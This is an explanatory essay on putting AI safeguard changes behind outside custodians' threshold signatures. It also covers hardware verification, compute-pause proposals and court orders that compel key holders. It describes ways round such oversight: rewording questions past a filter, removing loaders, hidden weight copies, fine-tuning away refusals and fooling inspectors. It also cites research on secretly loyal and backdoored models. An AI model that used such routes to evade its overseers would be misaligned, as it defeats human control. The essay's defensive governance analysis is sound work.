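
In this example, the invented developer whose chemistry filter annoyed teachers has five custodians, any three of whom can approve a release. They are the head of a testing laboratory, a university chemist, a lawyer, a security engineer at a hospital group that uses the chatbot, and a former weapons inspector. The filter gives each question a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score 0.60 or higher. The developer wants to raise that threshold to 0.75.

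On a Monday the developer submits manifest 42, which differs from manifest 41 only in the filter's setting and includes results from two tests. The current setting wrongly blocks 120 of 2,000 ordinary school questions, and the new one would block 30. The current setting misses 10 of 500 dangerous questions written by specialists, and the new one would miss 20. The laboratory runs the same tests on the files listed in the manifest and gets the same figures.

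Accepting ten more misses to avoid ninety wrong refusals may be a worse trade than it sounds, because someone who wants a harmful answer can reword the question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about a third of the time. At 4%, that rises to 56%. The true figures are probably higher, because a persistent person learns from each refusal.

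The chemist therefore ignores the averages and reads the chatbot's answers to the 20 questions that got through. Seventeen of the answers contain only information found in textbooks. The other three explain a step that amateurs usually get wrong. The lawyer and the hospital engineer have already approved the change, but on Thursday the chemist, the laboratory head and the inspector refuse. Two signatures don't meet the threshold, so manifest 41 stays in force.

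The three custodians sign their refusals and give reasons. Fernandez's system also treats a refusal as a signed decision, with a reason and a scope, so nobody can mistake it for a lost key. The developer learns what to fix, and any later investigator can see who objected.

Ten days later the developer submits manifest 43, with a filter retrained to catch the three kinds of question. At a setting of 0.75, the new filter misses 9 of the original 500 questions. But the developer has now seen the questions the old filter missed and could have trained the new one on them, so the laboratory writes 300 new questions. The filter misses 7 of these, or 2.3%, and nothing serious gets through. Four custodians approve the manifest.

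The loader then waits 48 hours before it accepts the manifest, and any custodian can withdraw a signature in that time. A delay like this might have saved Drift. Teachers get their looser filter about three weeks after the first request, and a wait like that for every change would be a problem for a developer with impatient customers.

### Tightening on a Friday night

Two months later, at 23:40 on a Friday, someone posts wording that gets past the filter. The developer wants to block everything that scores 0.40 or more until it can fix the filter properly. Two custodians are asleep, one is on a plane, and the lawyer has turned off her phone.

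A rule that lets the developer tighten safeguards without an outside signature solves this. The engineer on duty writes manifest 44 and signs it with the developer's own key. The loader compares it with manifest 43, finds that every fingerprint is the same and the blocking score is lower, and accepts it without the 48-hour wait. The custodians get a copy.

The loader can treat a lower blocking score as tightening only if the filter that produces the scores stays the same. If manifest 44 also replaced the filter with one that halved every question's score, a question that used to score 0.78 would score 0.39. It would get through at the new setting of 0.40, although the old filter blocked it at 0.75, so the safeguard would be looser despite the lower setting.

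By Monday the strict setting is blocking many chemistry lessons, and the developer wants to return to 0.75. If that counts as loosening, it needs three signatures and perhaps three weeks, and the engineer will hesitate to tighten the setting next time. If the developer can return whenever it likes, it can restore a setting that someone has publicly shown how to beat. A time limit seems a fair compromise. The developer could have, say, seven days to return to the last setting the custodians approved, and would need their signatures after that.

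Few changes tighten or loosen safeguards as clearly as a change to a blocking score. A retrained filter may catch more questions about explosives but fewer about poisons. A new paragraph of system instructions may make the model more careful with medical questions and, by accident, less careful with legal ones. The developer should not decide which changes count as loosening, since it wants them approved, and the loader cannot classify them because it only compares numbers and fingerprints.

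The workable approach is for the custodians to approve every change except those on a short list, which the loader accepts with the developer's signature alone. The custodians also approve the list itself, with the same threshold as a release, so the developer cannot lengthen it unnoticed. Fernandez applies the same principle to the register of people who may sign, which can be changed only by a decision signed by people already on it.

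Even a genuine tightening of safeguards can do harm. A parent whose child has swallowed drain cleaner may get a refusal at a setting of 0.40. More monitoring means more staff reading private conversations. A developer could also cut off the researchers who find its faults, or block questions about its own scandals, and call either a safety measure. The rule suits emergencies better than permanent changes, and the custodians should review each tightening afterwards even though they could not delay it.

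### What a custodian has to understand

Any careful person can do part of the job. The lawyer and her counterpart at the accounting company can both catch a swapped file by comparing fingerprints.

Judging the change is much harder. A custodian needs to know what improved, what became worse, who wrote the test questions, and whether the developer had seen them. Someone has to read the dangerous answers, and the developer will not want five people to have copies. In the example, the decision depended on three answers that only the chemist and perhaps the inspector could assess.

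Under a simple 3-of-5 rule, the lawyer, the engineer and the inspector could approve a release over the objections of both the chemist and the laboratory. If each custodian has a separate key, the loader can require that the laboratory be one of the three signers. That gives the laboratory a veto, and no release can be approved if it closes. The developer could appoint two laboratories and require a signature from either one, but it might then take its weaker requests to the more lenient one.

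The review workload may make the arrangement fail before any of these subtleties do. Suppose the developer makes 15 changes a week and each of five custodians needs two hours to review each change. Each custodian would spend 30 hours a week on reviews, which is roughly a full-time job, and the developer must not employ any of them. The developer would have to group its changes into weekly or monthly releases, and the custodians would need paid staff. Without either measure, custodians will start to approve whatever the developer recommends.

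Fernandez tested threshold approval in seven simulated scenarios of 1,000 events each, with three invented signers. His software behaved as he expected every time, accepting approvals with enough valid signatures and rejecting those with too few, those with a forged signature and those in which one person signed twice. This is useful evidence that a verifier can count signatures correctly and distinguish a missing signature from a forged one, but no simulation can yet show how people would behave as outside keyholders.

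But Alice, Bob and Carol were keys in a program, so the test could not show whether a tired chemist would read the attachments. Fernandez acknowledges that a person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision and the signature will still verify. His system guarantees only that the signer cannot later deny having made the decision.

### Permission built into the chips

A developer would find it harder to remove a verifier that the manufacturer had built into the chip. Several proposals use this idea, mostly to enforce government rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that report their location, which would help enforce export controls, and licensing regimes under which governments or developers could restrict the use of powerful chips.

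The engineering is far from finished. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for an open, publicly backed research programme to develop such tools, which suggests that they do not expect chip makers to do it unprompted. An undated forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) as not ready for deployment, with no active projects. It attributes this to weak incentives, since secure hardware needs a lot of money and earns little. It does mention two start-ups. Tamper Sec is developing physical protection that owners could add to existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself if tampered with.

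The proposal nearest to outside custody comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In his blog post *d/acc* (5 January 2025), he considered what regulation he would support if dangerous AI were perhaps five years away. He preferred to make people legally liable for harm. If he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

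Industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer devices, could contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three would have no military affiliation. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all of them. Buterin thought this would make it hard to exempt particular users, such as armed forces, and that random inspections could check compliance.

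Buterin's scheme reverses the gate's usual default. If the custodians do nothing under the loader design, the existing safeguards stay in place, whereas under his, AI computing stops worldwide if one body does nothing for a week. If each body has a 1% chance of missing any given week, through a strike, a lost key or a budget dispute, the chance that at least one misses a week during a year is 79%. Adding a fourth body and requiring any three of the four would cut the annual risk of an accidental stop to about 3%, but two bodies would then have to agree to force a pause. Chips could also store a few weeks' permission in advance, but this would delay any deliberate pause by the same amount.

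The bodies also would not be approving any particular model or set of safeguards, so a chip with this week's signatures would run a model with or without its filters. Buterin wanted a way to limit computing power, which cannot replace a check on changes to safeguards, although the same hardware could in principle check a manifest too. He called his proposals temporary stopgaps with holes in them, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

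### Access without a veto

In September 2026, AI developers promised outside evaluators and auditors access to their work. Access lets outsiders test a model, examine the developer's controls and report what they find. This could give the custodians in the example much of what they needed, especially a laboratory that tests the actual files. But if an evaluator concludes that a looser filter is dangerous, they can only say so, and the developer can still release it. An evaluator who held a key could delay the release by withholding a signature.

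Developers and reporters may describe both arrangements as "independent oversight". To show that outsiders have a veto, the developer would have to publish the custodians' public keys, the threshold, and the list of changes that need no outside signature. Someone the developer does not employ would have to confirm that the serving computers check the signatures. The contract would have to say who can remove a custodian, and how quickly.

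Fernandez wrote in September 2026 that he knew of no mechanism that tied each decision about a running AI agent to a named person's signature, although an inventor's claim to be first is weak evidence about what others have done. The best proof that a developer had given outsiders a veto would be a public record of the custodians refusing a release, along with the loader's logs from the following week showing the old manifest still in use.

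## What could a developer still do without the keyholders?

The loader runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer's staff can replace it. The root of the domain name system is different. ICANN points out that internet providers, businesses and others run the resolvers that check its signatures. Before the latest key change, ICANN told administrators to check their own settings instead of assuming that the automatic update had worked. If ICANN's managers broke open the volunteers' boxes and signed something indefensible, those administrators could stop trusting the key.

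An AI developer that disliked its custodians could replace the list of public keys in its loader overnight. It would not need anyone outside the company to agree, and outsiders might never find out.

### Who else could run the check

A developer that rents its servers could ask the cloud company to run the loader at a level of the machine that the developer's staff cannot alter. Removing the loader would then require both companies to cooperate. But the cloud company may have reason to go along with the developer, since it earns a lot from such a customer, and some cloud companies own shares in the developers they host. A developer with its own data centres does not have this option.

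Customers' software could also check a server's attestation before sending a question, but the developer could still run an unapproved release for customers whose software doesn't check. If 2% of its servers ran one, 100 checks of randomly chosen servers would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. But if the developer can recognise inspectors' requests and send them only to approved servers, no number of checks will find the others. The check therefore belongs in the software that every customer uses.

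A public log, which nobody can quietly edit because many outsiders keep copies, would make those checks harder to evade. The developer would enter every manifest with its signatures, and customers' software would connect only to servers whose release appeared in the log. This would prevent the developer from showing one manifest to the hospital and another to a school. The developer could still enter a release that the custodians had refused, but anyone could see that the signatures were missing.

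These checks depend on attestation, which relies on hardware isolation. Researchers have defeated that isolation, usually with physical access to the machine, and the developer often has that access. An attestation is therefore better evidence when the server is in someone else's building. Verifiers built into the chips are not ready to replace attestation.

### Protection against the people in charge

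The chief executive may be the person best placed to remove the loader. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a developer's security must hold against even its most senior staff.

The report warns that a few people could seize power over a country if they had sole use of AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict what ordinary employees can do with them. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored access to a model without guardrails, arguing that it would make her more productive or reduce the company's legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. She could also have the next model trained with what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, so that it serves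 her interests while appearing to serve everyone's.

Forethought suggests that companies keep unguarded models out of one person's hands by logging and monitoring all use, requiring several people's permission to use them, or not training them. It recommends preventing secret loyalties by dividing development between teams and having several people review all the code. It also recommends taking a fingerprint of the weights straight after training, storing it in several safe places and checking regularly that the weights still match it.

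Outside custody would strengthen some of these measures, because a chief executive cannot dismiss the chemist or the hospital's engineer if the custody contract is well drafted. Five custodians in five organisations could also each keep a fingerprint of the weights, so anyone who altered the weights would have to alter all five records to hide the change. A signed manifest would help stop anyone swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt, which is one of the aims in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*.

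Custody cannot show whether the original model was sound. A fingerprint taken after training covers whatever training put in, including a secret loyalty, and the custodians would then protect the tampered model against correction. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They consider all the main defences, from securing the computers to auditing the data and the finished model, significantly underdeveloped.

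According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, researchers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that audits of behaviour alone don't detect. The custodians in the chemistry example judged the chatbot mostly by its answers, so they could miss a secret loyalty too. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and its history of changes. The lawyer could not make good use of that access, though a testing laboratory might.

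### Copies and further training

Even a perfect check on the public servers would miss copies of the model stored elsewhere. Training a large model produces many saved versions, and researchers, testers and backup systems may have copies of the final one. The developer could run any of these on a machine without a loader. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Even after encrypting the weights so that only the custodians can release them, the developer may still have an earlier unencrypted copy.

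An audited inventory would narrow this gap. The developer would list every copy, with its fingerprint, its location and who can read it, and an auditor would check the list against the storage systems and their access logs. The audit could confirm that the listed copies are where they should be, but could not prove that nobody had made another.

An auditor can count chips more easily than files. Serving a large model to the public takes racks of processors, so an auditor with the electricity bills and a record of each rack's work has a fair chance of noticing an unlisted model in heavy use. A copy that served only a handful of executives would need little hardware and would probably escape notice.

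Staff can also fine-tune the approved weights, meaning train them further. A modest amount of fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. The loader on the public servers would reject the altered model, but researchers can run any model on their research machines. Forethought acknowledges that technical staff fine-tune models constantly, that any such run could produce a model that breaks the original rules, and that nobody yet has a robust defence.

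It suggests requiring more people's approval for the biggest computing jobs. That would catch the training of a new model more reliably than fine-tuning, which needs far less computing. Custodians could not review hundreds of experiments a week, but the company could log them and let an auditor examine a sample, which would find some abuses after they happened.

### Models that stay inside

Employees often use a model long before customers do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general release, so a gate that covered only general releases would never have applied.

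Anthropic also kept "helpful only" versions of that model, which lacked its safeguards. It had a legitimate reason to do so. Testers need to see a model's answers to judge how much it could help someone with dangerous virology, and Anthropic used one of these versions in such a trial.

A developer could also put such versions behind the gate, storing them only in encrypted form and requiring three custodians' approval before staff could use them for a named test with an end date. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor suggested that companies could fine-tune a model for each evaluation and delete the weights afterwards. Custody would make the deletion easier to believe, because if three of the five custodians erase their shares, the other two cannot rebuild the key. Every encrypted copy would then become unreadable at once, though an unencrypted copy on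 a researcher's drive would survive.

So far, the law does more to make developers explain their internal use of models than to restrict it. As Delaney and colleagues describe them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) require developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to guard against insider threats, but applies only to those that sign it. A developer that wrote its custodians' role into its published plan would make a voluntary check legally binding, at least until it revised the plan.

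### A new model or a new owner

The developer could leave the approved model untouched and build another. RAND, an American research institute, observes that a company can keep a model's weights in one place and secure them, but the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. Custodians who hold the key to one model therefore have no control over the staff who could train the next.

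The custody contract could require a manifest for every model that the developer offers to anyone, and a loader run by the cloud company could enforce this by starting only models that have one. The parties would have to define "model" by something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. The developer could then keep a model just below that threshold, or train its next one through a subsidiary that had not signed the contract.

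The developer could sell the weights to someone who never agreed to the gate. If the weights are unencrypted, the buyer can run them immediately. In an American bankruptcy, the trustee might also reject the custody contract. Encryption would strengthen the custodians' position, because they could withhold their key shares until the buyer signed the same terms. The buyer would argue that they were withholding something it had paid for, and a court might agree. A legal duty that applied to whoever owned the model would protect the arrangement better than a contract.

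Anyone who takes over servers that are already running, whether a buyer or a government, gets a working service until the machines restart.

### What a bypass leaves behind

The best argument for appointing custodians despite the many ways around them is that a developer cannot easily bypass them by accident. Forethought makes a similar argument for its own recommendations. It concedes that a determined leader could remove many of them, but it thinks that many people who would abuse power are opportunists, who would act if the chance arose but would not go to great lengths to create it.

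Suppose a sales manager at the hypothetical developer wants a looser filter for one large customer. Without a gate, he can ask an engineer to change a number, and both may soon forget about it. The gate means he has to ask her to set up twenty servers without the loader. She knows what the loader is for, and she can refuse, keep the message or call a custodian. If she agrees, he cannot later claim it was an oversight. The company has also told its customers that every release needs three outside signatures, which would then be untrue. In many countries, that could lead to claims from customers, investors or regulators.

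The evidence has to be kept outside the company, or the people who arranged the bypass can delete it. Each server could send all five custodians a signed daily report naming the manifest it was running. If the number of servers reporting fell from 400 to 380, the custodians would ask why. They would learn about new servers that had never reported only through an invoice, an inspection or an employee who disclosed them. The custodians also need a contractual right to publish what they learn, or they may discover a bypass and be bound to keep it secret.

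Automation weakens this reply, because much of the evidence comes from the people whose help the manager needs. Forethought expects AI systems to take over much of the work of AI development, and an executive who can direct those systems would not need to persuade engineers. It proposes training the systems to refuse to help anyone get around security and to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. An executive who can retrain the systems can presumably undo this training, so the custodians should also receive a log of executives' instructions in real time.

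### What the gate costs

The most obvious drawback is slower fixes. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, favours requiring several people to authorise critical updates, but expects such security measures to impose a "non-negligible productivity tax". He thinks they need little new research and that the hard part is putting them into practice. Forethought points out that companies are more likely to keep a measure under pressure if it places little burden on them.

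Depending on keyholders causes the most trouble in an emergency. The developer can lower a blocking score on its own, but that does not help if the filter program starts to crash, because a repaired program has a new fingerprint and so needs the custodians. Suppose this happens on a Sunday, when each custodian has a 60% chance of answering within an hour. At least three of the five will answer 68% of the time, so the developer is locked out for that hour in nearly one emergency out of three. With nine custodians and the same threshold of three, the chance of reaching enough of them rises to about 97%, but the developer could then take every doubtful request to the three most likely to agree. Paying five custodians to be on call would be better.

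The contract could also include an emergency override that lets the developer sign a release alone. The release would run for 72 hours, and the public log would show the override immediately. A dishonest developer could use the override repeatedly, but each use would be public. Without an override, staff who have a broken service and can't reach a custodian may remove the loader and be slow to restore it.

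If overworked custodians start to approve everything, the developer effectively controls the key without bribing anyone. Even conscientious custodians achieve little if they work separately. Blocking a release takes three refusals, so if each custodian has an even chance of spotting a dangerous change, the group will stop it half the time, the same as one custodian would alone. Requiring every custodian to read the others' objections before signing would probably help more than adding custodians.

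Deliberate tests would show whether the custodians are paying attention. Forethought wants a team to try to obtain unguarded models and insert secret loyalties under realistic conditions. The same team could occasionally send the custodians a bad manifest, confined to a test server, and publish how many signed it.

The gate may also reduce outside scrutiny. A regulator with ten models to examine may leave the one with five distinguished custodians until last, and a hospital may skip its own tests. But the custodians approved only one set of files, based on the evidence they were given. Their approval does not prove that the model is safe, and it does not cover what employees run internally. Few outsiders can assess a chemistry filter, and the developer may have recruited two of the best as custodians. Once they have signed manifest 43, they owe the company confidentiality and have some reason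 to defend their decision. The developer should therefore give the same access to testers who hold no key, and let them publish criticisms of releases that the custodians approved.

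## Can a court or government force a custodian to hand over a share or to sign?

A manager who wants to bypass the custodians needs help from engineers and has something to hide, whereas a prosecutor can make the same demand openly and ask a judge to enforce it. For example, she might suspect that a shopkeeper who uses the invented accounting company's software keeps a second set of books, and want his computer to install an update that copies them. The computer accepts only updates signed with the company's key, which any three of the five custodians can use together. She could demand three shares, seek an order that three custodians sign her update, or go to the company instead.

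Three shares would let her sign any number of updates for all 40,000 customers until the company changed its key. If the custodians were forced to sign instead, she would get one update, which her technicians could write to run only on the shopkeeper's machine. A custodian who worries about the other customers should therefore prefer signing to handing over a share. But American courts have a routine procedure for making people hand things over, and no settled one for making them approve something.

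### Subpoenas for a share

In an American lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can subpoena someone outside the case without first asking a judge. If that person objects in writing, the lawyer has to persuade a judge to enforce the subpoena. In a criminal investigation, the subpoena comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether to bring charges, though the prosecutor usually chooses what to ask for. Grand jury subpoenas are harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a judge should reject one as irrelevant only if there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation.

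Either kind of subpoena covers documents, data and objects in the recipient's "possession, custody or control". The lecturer possesses a share on a memory stick in her desk. If her share is in an HSM that will not release it, the prosecutor can demand the device. Control is wider than possession. Some federal courts ask whether the recipient has a legal right to obtain the thing, and others ask whether the recipient could get it in practice. If the accounting company's contract lets it recall the shares at any time, one subpoena to the company might reach all five. A contract meant to keep the custodians independent should not include that right.

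A share is not evidence of anything by itself, so in an ordinary lawsuit a judge would probably ask why anyone needed it. If the dispute concerned an encrypted archive, it would be simpler to order the archive's owner to produce the documents. A demand for shares is more likely in a criminal investigation, where prosecutors may want to read data that its owner refuses to decrypt.

Custodians can make old shares useless by refreshing them. Erasing the old shares every quarter under a written schedule is good practice, but erasing one after a subpoena arrives could be obstruction of justice. So could an unscheduled refresh meant to spoil a share that a colleague has just surrendered.

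A custodian who ignores a valid subpoena risks being jailed for contempt, and few volunteers would hold out for even a week. A federal statute lets a judge jail a witness who refuses to provide information, for at most 18 months and no longer than the proceeding lasts. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant who said he had forgotten the passwords to his encrypted drives, spent more than four years in jail before a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that this limit applied to him.

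In Britain, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the police, with permission, require someone to disclose a key to encrypted data. Refusal can bring up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. The Act's definition of a key includes data that works only in combination with other keys, so a share of a decryption key almost certainly qualifies. But the Act exempts keys that are meant only for signing and have never been used for anything else. A British custodian of the accounting company's signing key would therefore have good grounds to refuse such a demand, unlike a custodian of a medical archive's decryption key.

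### The right to silence

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says that nobody can be compelled to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. It does not protect the contents of papers someone wrote voluntarily. But in *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court recognised that handing something over can be testimony, because it may admit that the thing exists, that the person has it and that it is genuine. If the government already knows all this, the admission adds nothing and the protection does not apply. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the protection applied because prosecutors had sent a broad subpoena without knowing which papers existed and built a case from the 13,120 pages they received.

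The privilege against self-incrimination rarely helps a custodian, because most custodians have committed no crime. The lecturer cannot refuse on the ground that her share might incriminate the shopkeeper or the company. If she feared prosecution herself, the government could promise not to use her act of production against her and then compel her to hand over the share.

People who hold records for an organisation have still less protection. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president and sole shareholder of two small companies had to produce their records even if doing so might incriminate him, though the prosecution could not tell the jury that he personally had produced them. This rule clearly covers an auditor whose firm is the named custodian. The retired engineer, who signed up in his own name, could argue that his share belongs to no organisation. The court had applied the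 rule to a three-member law partnership in 1974, but no reported decision appears to address five strangers who share a custody contract.

Some custodians protect a share with a passphrase they keep only in memory, and a demand to reveal it looks more like a demand for testimony. State supreme courts have disagreed over phone and computer passwords. Pennsylvania and Indiana protected suspects who refused, while Massachusetts and New Jersey allowed courts to compel them. The US Supreme Court declined to take up the question in 2020 and 2021. All of these cases concerned suspects, who had far more to fear from giving up a password than a typical custodian would.

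### Lavabit gives up its keys

Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with more than 400,000 users. In June 2013 a federal court ordered him to help the FBI record who one user was emailing and when. The target was Edward Snowden, who had just leaked documents from the National Security Agency. Lavabit encrypted its connections, so the FBI's recording device was useless without the private keys that protected every customer's connection.

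Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days. Prosecutors wanted it in real time and did not want to depend on him. They obtained a grand jury subpoena and then a search warrant for the keys. On 1 August the judge ordered Levison to hand them over. He printed them on 11 pages in type so small that prosecutors called it illegible. To use them, the FBI would have had to type in 2,560 characters without a mistake. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied the keys electronically. Levison complied after two days and closed the service, under orders not to explain why.

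In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding. It did not decide whether the law entitled the government to the keys, because Levison had not properly raised his objections in the lower court. The case is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Still, a judge ordered a company to surrender keys that exposed all its customers so that the government could investigate one of them, and the company gave them up two days after the fines began.

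If Lavabit's keys had been split among five people, with any three able to use them, prosecutors would have had to serve three people. One judge could have signed all three orders in the same afternoon if those people lived within the court's reach. Any delay might still have helped, since any of the three could have hired a lawyer who raised the objections that Levison missed.

### Ledger Recover

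Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, announced a backup service with a monthly fee in May 2023. A customer's device would encrypt the secret from which it derives its keys, split it into three fragments and send one each to Ledger, Coincover and EscrowTech. Any two fragments could restore the secret after an identity check. Many customers were angry because they had assumed that no secret could leave the device, and Ledger delayed the launch until October.

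Ledger's chief executive, Pascal Gauthier, said in a podcast interview that the one real concern was that a government could subpoena the companies holding the fragments. He thought ordinary customers need not worry, because governments use subpoenas for serious crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking. He understated their reach, since lawyers also use subpoenas in divorces and business disputes, although a judge might well refuse to order access to someone's savings in such cases.

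The service protects customers well against a thief inside one company but much less against a government, because all three custodians are businesses that routinely comply with legal demands, and two orders are enough. With a threshold of three out of three, an investigator would have to reach every company, but there would be no backup if one of them closed.

### An order to sign

A subpoena makes people produce things that already exist. The prosecutor would need a different kind of order to make the custodians sign her update, because the signature does not exist until they create it. In the United States, the most likely basis for such an order is the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other powers.

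The main precedent is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The court gave weight to the company's close connection with the matter, the small burden on the company and the FBI's need for its help. It also noted that telephone companies routinely used the same equipment for their own purposes.

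In February 2016 the Justice Department used the act against Apple. Agents had the iPhone of a man who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that removed this limit, and to sign it so that the phone would accept it. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten staff two to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had considered granting such a power and had not done so, and that courts would soon receive many similar requests.

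Apple's free-speech argument matters most to custodians. American appeals courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, although they let governments regulate what code does. Apple said that forcing it to write and sign software it considered dangerous would make it express a view it rejected. The Justice Department replied that it wanted a tool for one phone and that the public would hear no message. It added in a footnote that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred, and cited the Lavabit decision. Both sides understood that surrendering the key would be far worse for Apple than using it once.

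No higher court resolved these questions. In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge refused on 29 February to make Apple unlock a phone, partly because Congress had not authorised such orders. In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help, and the government dropped its request. The government challenged the New York refusal, but that case ended in April when someone supplied the passcode.

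The accounting company's custodians would have a weaker claim of burden than Apple, because signing takes minutes and the tools already exist. They could argue that the real burden is losing their purpose, since nobody would trust custodians who sign whatever a prosecutor writes. Their free-speech claim might be stronger. The chatbot's chemist signs a release to certify that she has examined it and approves, so a compelled signature would force her to endorse it falsely. A judge could answer this by letting her publish a note saying she signed under orders, and the loader would still accept the signature.

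Broad use of the act has some appellate support. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the order under the act that Rawls decrypt his drives. But Rawls was a suspect ordered to decrypt his own data, and the court reviewed his main constitutional objection under a lenient standard because he had not raised it in time. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on an order that an outside custodian use a share.

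### Oasis obeys the High Court

An English court has forced key holders to act. In February 2022 a hacker stole about $320 million of cryptocurrency from Wormhole, a service that moves funds between blockchains. Jump Crypto, a trading company with a stake in Wormhole, covered the loss. The hacker later put some of the money into vaults on Oasis, an online platform that people could use without handing over their funds.

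On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve certain assets in the hacker's vaults. The platform's controllers used their multi-signature power to let a court-authorised party move the assets to its own wallet. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, valued the assets at about $225 million and reported that approval from any four of the twelve signers was enough. Oasis said the retrieval was possible only because of a weakness in its administrative access, which outside security researchers had shown it a few days earlier.

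The order had a conventional purpose, since English judges often order people to help return stolen property. The case shows that multi-signature control is no defence once a court has jurisdiction over enough signers, or over the company that directs them. It is a weaker guide to whether a court could order signers to approve a software release they think unsafe, because that would not involve stolen property. The court's full reasoning does not appear to be public.

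The Oasis signers could move the hacker's assets because their power was wider than anybody had realised. A judge can order less from custodians who can only approve or reject a numbered release than from custodians who can rewrite the whole system. A developer designing a gate should therefore give its custodians only the emergency powers they need.

### Orders that custodians may not discuss

A custodian who receives a federal grand jury subpoena can usually warn the others, because the federal rules put no duty of secrecy on witnesses. Other demands can be secret, such as national security letters, which the FBI can send without a judge's approval. The FBI can forbid the recipient to mention the letter, but the recipient can make the FBI justify the secrecy in court. The version that applies to communications companies covers only a customer's name, address, length of service and billing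 records, so the FBI can't use it to demand a share or a signature.

Britain's technical capability notices go much further. Liberty (2026), a civil rights group, describes them as secret orders that make companies change their services so that the government can use its surveillance powers. The notices can require a company to remove encryption that it applied itself. The Home Secretary issues them under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, with the approval of a senior judge acting as a commissioner.

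In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received such a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes a later court filing in which the reported notice covered iCloud users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The Home Office asked for even the existence of the case to be kept secret, but judges Singh and Johnson rejected the request in April 2025.

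In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The second notice was believed to cover only British users, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an account on the community news site anoni.net. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal judges now handling the case, record that Apple's first claim ended because of a change of circumstances and that Apple brought a second in July 2026.

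On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges confirmed publicly that the government had given Apple a notice. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from a barristers' chambers, the judges reasoned that confirmation would reveal nothing new because the government had allowed Apple to brief American officials and, they inferred, had authorised briefings to the press. The contents of the notice remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on this in the first half of 2027.

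Apple argues that the act does not let the government regulate the security a company offers its customers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires. A government spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said the notice simply requires Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. British customers currently cannot turn the feature on, and those who already have it must eventually turn it off. On the day of the ruling, Apple had reportedly set no deadline for this.

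Secrecy also limited whom Apple could ask for help. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the issue further with Congress. Five custodians under a similar gag could not consult one another, and each might assume the other four were still free to refuse.

### Why governments go to the developer

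Apple's Advanced Data Protection is a form of distributed custody, since it leaves the keys with millions of customers. The British government gave a notice to Apple, which designs the system, rather than pursuing those customers one by one. Apple then stopped offering the feature.

An AI developer is exposed in the same way. It has one address and a legal department, while its custodians may be spread over five organisations. It could also lose business licences and government contracts. The prosecutor in the accounting example could ask a judge to make the company replace the public key on the shopkeeper's computer, which would take one order instead of three.

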